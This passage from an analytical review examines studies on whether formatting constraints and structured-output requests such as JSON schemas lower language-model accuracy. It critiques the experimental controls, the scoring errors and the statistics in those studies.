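The subtraction is still rough, because rewording changes the problem itself, while the constraints only add text after it. *AgentDiff* found that rewording can change more answers than other edits of the same size. If that happened here, the subtraction removes too much. Irrelevant instructions of the same length, placed after the problem, would be a closer control.

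The result also depends on how the prompt presents the constraints. Qi and colleagues tried putting the constraints before the problem, telling the model to put the correct solution first, and telling it to think before writing an answer that met the constraints. Qwen3-32B's score stayed between 91.2% and 91.4% throughout. GLM-Z1-32B fell from 89.9% to 77.9% under the think-first template, which raises the loss that rewording doesn't explain from 8 points to 20. OpenReasoning-Nemotron-14B rose to 94.6% when the constraints came first, and its remaining loss of 1.1 points could easily be noise.

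Qi and colleagues conclude that the loss in accuracy isn't an artefact of how they arranged the prompt. That is fair for the average, but for some models the size of the loss depends largely on the arrangement. Two of the templates also add other requests, so they aren't just rewordings of the same instruction.

In maths, adding more constraints did little further harm. Across the 15 smaller models, 87.5% to 90.4% of solutions stayed correct with one constraint, depending on its type, and 87.0% with all five. If each constraint interfered with the reasoning, five should do clearly more harm than one. We would expect most of the loss to appear with the first edit if unstable answers were simply changing, but also if interference quickly levelled off. In programming, 70.0% to 87.4% of solutions stayed correct with one constraint and 64% with five, so the constraints themselves probably do more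 of the damage there.

Some of that damage has nothing to do with reasoning. One task asked for a function named "are_intervals_intersecting", and an added constraint required the word "close" in a function or variable name. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote correct code but named the function "are_close_intervals_intersecting", so it failed the task. A developer whose program calls that function would rightly count this as a side effect, but it isn't evidence that the constraint made the model worse at programming.

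The maths losses include similar cases, in which the scorer rejected the form of an answer that a language model judged correct. Qi and colleagues used the language model's judgements to classify failures but didn't recalculate SustainScore with them.

The rewording control covered only maths, so the larger losses on programming and multi-fact questions have no baseline. It also left out Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose 3.3-point loss on maths is smaller than the loss from rewording alone in five of the six models tested. The evidence that the constraints themselves lower accuracy is therefore good for a few open models on maths, where the loss is roughly 3 to 8 points with the default template, and much weaker elsewhere.

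### The 2024 dispute about structured output

Developers often ask for structured output, an answer in a fixed format that a program can read. Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Let Me Speak Freely?*, reported that such requests significantly reduce reasoning ability. To guard against wording effects, they combined three task descriptions with three versions of each format, for a total of nine prompts.

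The results varied greatly with the details of the request. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, Claude 3 Haiku scored 86.5% in plain text and 87.0% when told only to reply in JSON. When the prompt also gave a schema, which lists the required fields, the average fell to 23.4%, with a standard deviation of 22.9 points across prompts. About 60% of the model's JSON answers on this benchmark failed to parse, which probably explains much of the fall. GPT-3.5 Turbo's score fell from 76.0% to 49.3% with almost no parsing failures, so something else must explain that drop.

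The format may have stopped the model from reasoning before it answered. On a word puzzle, GPT-3.5 Turbo put the "answer" field before the "reason" field in every response when it used JSON mode, an API setting that makes the output valid JSON.

In November 2024, .txt published Kurt's reply, *Say What You Mean*. The company makes software that forces models to produce valid structured output, so it has a commercial interest in the question. Kurt's main objection was that the prompts weren't comparable. One prompt for JSON mode told the model to "use the tool" without mentioning JSON or naming the fields to fill in.

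Kurt reran three tasks with new prompts and Llama 3 8B. The model scored 77% without enforced structure and 78% with it on GSM8K, 73% and 77% on the word puzzle, and 41% and 44% on a task about tracking shuffled objects. Kurt concluded that structured generation improves performance. But the puzzle had only 150 questions, so the 4-point gain is six questions and could easily be chance.

The reply also changed what the experiment measured. In *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs*, Castillo (2024) found that on two of the three tasks, Kurt's prompts asked for JSON in both arms, but only one arm enforced it. The comparison therefore tested the enforcement and couldn't show whether asking for JSON lowered accuracy. When Castillo rewrote the prompts so that one arm asked for plain text, the differences for Llama 3 8B stayed small.

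GPT-4o-mini gave a different result. On the shuffled objects, it scored 95.1% in plain text and 89.8% with an enforced JSON schema. When Castillo added three solved examples to each prompt, the scores fell to 92.7% and 65.9%. The gap grew from 5 points to 27 although the required format was the same, so neither gap can be treated as the effect of asking for JSON.

### The request and its enforcement

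In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) separated the effect of requesting a format from the effect of enforcing it, which the earlier dispute had mixed together. They tested ten models on maths, science questions and logic puzzles, using JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX. Models answered freely in one condition and were asked for a format in the second. The third condition used the same request but also blocked any token that would break the format. In six open-weight models, the request alone lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and enforcement lowered it by another 1.6.

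Of 144 comparisons between free and formatted answers in those models, 72 showed a significant loss of accuracy with formatting and 4 a significant gain. Chance alone would produce about seven significant results, with gains about as common as losses. Comparisons for the same model and task share one set of free answers, so they aren't independent, but chance variation in those sets is unlikely to explain losses across so many models and tasks.

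Most of the newer commercial models did not have this problem. Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano scored 1 to 3 points higher on average when the prompt requested a format without enforcing it. The older GPT-5 nano lost 5.2 points.

Lee and colleagues also found that their original scoring program missed correct maths answers inside unfamiliar markup. When they had a language model judge the answers instead, the average loss on maths fell from 10.1 points to 6.6, so about a third of the apparent side effect had come from scoring errors.

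They presented each format in three ways: with a formal grammar, with two examples, or with both. These count as versions of the same request because the required fields stay the same. The table shows the change in accuracy relative to free answers, in percentage points and without enforcement. Its four combinations illustrate how much the versions can differ.

| Model, task and format | Grammar | Examples | Both |
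|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B, maths, JSON | −6.4 | −8.8 | −5.3 |
| Qwen3 8B, logic puzzles, LaTeX | −31.3 | −9.5 | −9.7 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B, maths, XML | −4.6 | +0.6 | −8.2 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano, maths, XML | −1.4 | −44.9 | +3.7 |

For Qwen3 32B, the average loss is 6.8 points. The earlier calculation for a small number of versions gives a 95% interval of −11.3 to −2.4 for the change in score, not including uncertainty from the choice of questions. This is reasonable evidence that asking for JSON lowers that model's maths score regardless of how the prompt explains the format. For Nemotron 3 Nano, the average loss of 14.2 points comes almost entirely from one version, so it is weak evidence about XML in general.

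Lee and colleagues' prompts that asked for a format were longer than their free prompt, and they did not test a free prompt padded with filler to the same length. They also did not give the free prompt two solved examples, so the effect of the examples cannot be separated from that of the format.

Prompt length probably doesn't explain the whole loss in accuracy, because most of the loss disappeared when models reasoned in a hidden scratchpad before answering the same prompts. The format may have made the models reason less. About 71% of the structured answers were shorter than the free-form ones, so part of the loss from asking for JSON could come from giving shorter answers.

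One of Lee and colleagues' results has the same problem as SustainScore. They report that 24.1% of answers that were right in free form became wrong when the prompt requested a format. They sampled one answer per question at a temperature of 1, so answers could vary between runs, and they did not repeat the free-form arm to measure how many right answers would have become wrong without the format request.

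Average accuracy fell only from 61.5% to 57.3%. Losing 24.1% of the right answers would lower accuracy by about 15 points, so the models must have gained about 11 points on questions they originally got wrong. SustainScore's method would have counted only the 15-point loss.

### Is JSON mode the same instruction as a long schema?

*Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) included a better control for the content of the request. It tested models on 100 hard maths problems with three prompts. The first, at 82 characters, told the model to think step by step. The second, at 1,280 characters, asked for labelled plain-text sections covering the known values, the approach, each step and a final check. The third, at 1,774 characters, asked for much the same material as JSON. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over three runs.

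| Prompt | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think step by step | 89.3 | 88.7 | 62.3 |
| Detailed plain text | 89.0 | 80.7 | 53.7 |
| Detailed JSON | 88.7 | 52.5 | 34.3 |

GPT-4o-mini lost 28 points in all. The detailed plain-text prompt reproduces about 9 of them, and the other 19 appear only with JSON. The JSON prompt is more than a third longer than the plain-text one, but it's hard to attribute such a large difference to 500 extra characters.

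Haiku's larger loss, 36 points, is harder to interpret because 49% of its JSON answers had run into the output limit of 2,048 tokens. When Fan raised the limit to 8,192, the JSON score rose to 84.0%, above the 80.7% for detailed plain text. There is no plain-text score under the higher limit, so we can't fairly estimate how JSON itself affects Haiku's accuracy. The limit made little difference for GPT-4o-mini because none of its answers had been cut off.

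In a separate comparison, Fan tested GPT-4o-mini with JSON mode instead of the long written schema. The model scored 60% with free text, 51% in JSON mode and 34% with the schema. The 9-point gap between free text and JSON mode wasn't significant (p = 0.12), but the 26-point gap between free text and the schema was. JSON mode may still lower accuracy, since the 95% interval, judging by the p-value, runs from a loss of about 20 points to a gain of about 2.

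JSON mode and the schema are different instructions, not two wordings of one, so their results shouldn't be averaged. JSON mode requires only valid syntax. The schema requires the model to restate the problem, classify it, estimate its difficulty, list possible mistakes, check every step and suggest another method of verification. Average answer length fell from 752 tokens in free text to 436 in JSON mode, but rose to 852 with the schema. The 17-point difference in accuracy between the two therefore mostly reflects their different requirements, and a study that called both "JSON" could report very different effects depending on which it used.

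GPT-4o-mini scored 59.0% without JSON and 58.3% with one of Fan's shorter schemas, which had one field for reasoning and one for the answer. It scored 47.1% with another that required an approach and a list of steps, and 36.3% with the full schema. A short request for JSON lowered the score by only 0.7 points, so the syntax can't be the main problem.

Removing the reasoning field can lower accuracy more than adding twenty other fields. GPT-4o scored 58.7% with the two-field schema but 17.0% with a schema that had only an answer field. As with the answer-first responses in Tam and colleagues' experiment, the model could not write out its reasoning before answering.

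The difference in demands also helps explain why Lee and colleagues found that Claude Haiku 4.5 gained about a point on maths when asked for JSON, while Fan found a loss of 36 points. Lee and colleagues used simple fields for reasoning and the answer, and allowed 8,192 tokens. Fan used the long schema and harder problems, and allowed a quarter as many tokens.

Fan argues that formatting competes with reasoning for limited capacity, so it harms only models close to their limits. One piece of evidence is that Haiku and GPT-4o-mini recovered 80% to 87% of the lost accuracy when a prompt told them to solve the problem freely before converting the solution to JSON. But that prompt also used a much simpler schema than the one it was compared with. A fair comparison would keep the schema the same and change only when the model fills it in.

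Another problem is that one result did not hold up in an exact repeat. In a test of schemas of different lengths, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 93% with the long schema, which supports the idea that strong models can handle it. Two later runs scored 60% and 63%, while Sonnet's scores with the other prompts stayed stable. Fan attributes the drop to a change in Anthropic's service and keeps the original figure. Even if that is right, the change affected only the long-schema condition, so a developer using the later service would have seen a side effect of about 30 points.

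The results for the strongest model tested, Claude Opus 4.7, are also uncertain. JSON lowered its score by 5.3 points on competition maths (p = 0.09) and 4.0 on graduate-level science (p = 0.17). Pooling the two gives p = 0.024, but Fan chose to pool them after seeing the results, and including a third benchmark raises p to 0.17.

### Formatting instructions and MMLU

Other formatting instructions may lower accuracy too. *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (Mittal, March 2026) combined benchmark questions with 15 kinds of instruction, such as writing in capitals, avoiding commas or ending with a set phrase. Accuracy on MMLU fell from 82.2% to 76.5% for o4-mini, from 77.8% to 68.4% for DeepSeek-V3.1 and from 81.1% to 71.3% for Llama 3.3 70B.

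The only control was the bare question, so no control prompt contained filler, a paraphrase or an irrelevant instruction. The other arm's prompts opened with "IMPORTANT FORMATTING INSTRUCTION", gave the instruction and the question, and closed with a reminder to follow all the formatting instructions. Using 90 different instructions averages out the quirks of each one, but all of them had the same emphatic wording around them, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the formatting from that of the capitals and the reminder. Mittal also wrote a plainer version of the prompt but reports only how well models obeyed it, not their MMLU accuracy with it.

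The size of the drop is also uncertain. Mittal's significance tests cover obedience but not accuracy. The questions with added instructions were run three times, but the three MMLU baselines correspond to exactly 74, 70 and 73 right answers out of 90, which suggests that the bare questions were run only once. If so, the standard error of each drop is about 5 points, and only Llama's drop is at least two standard errors.

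The scorer may have caused some of the drop. It searched for the phrase "The answer is" followed by a letter and, if it found no match, took the first capital A, B, C or D in the response. That rule could easily pick the wrong letter from a response written entirely in capitals. For example, it would take the C in "CORRECT" from "THE CORRECT ANSWER IS B". Six of the 90 instructions required capitals, so misreading all of those responses could lower measured accuracy by up to about 5 points.

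On trivia questions, the scorer accepted the right answer anywhere in the response and ignored capitalisation, and no model's accuracy fell by more than a point. But trivia also needs less reasoning than MMLU, so this result doesn't show whether the MMLU losses came from the scoring or from weaker reasoning. Rescoring the saved MMLU responses with a judge would distinguish the two.

Mittal's most striking figure is a fall in o4-mini's maths accuracy from 93% to 27%. The model scored 93% when given one GSM8K problem at a time without a formatting instruction, and 27% when given three at once with a formatting instruction. It scored 54% with five problems and an instruction, so the number of problems alone doesn't explain the fall. Measuring the instruction's effect would require testing three problems at once without it.
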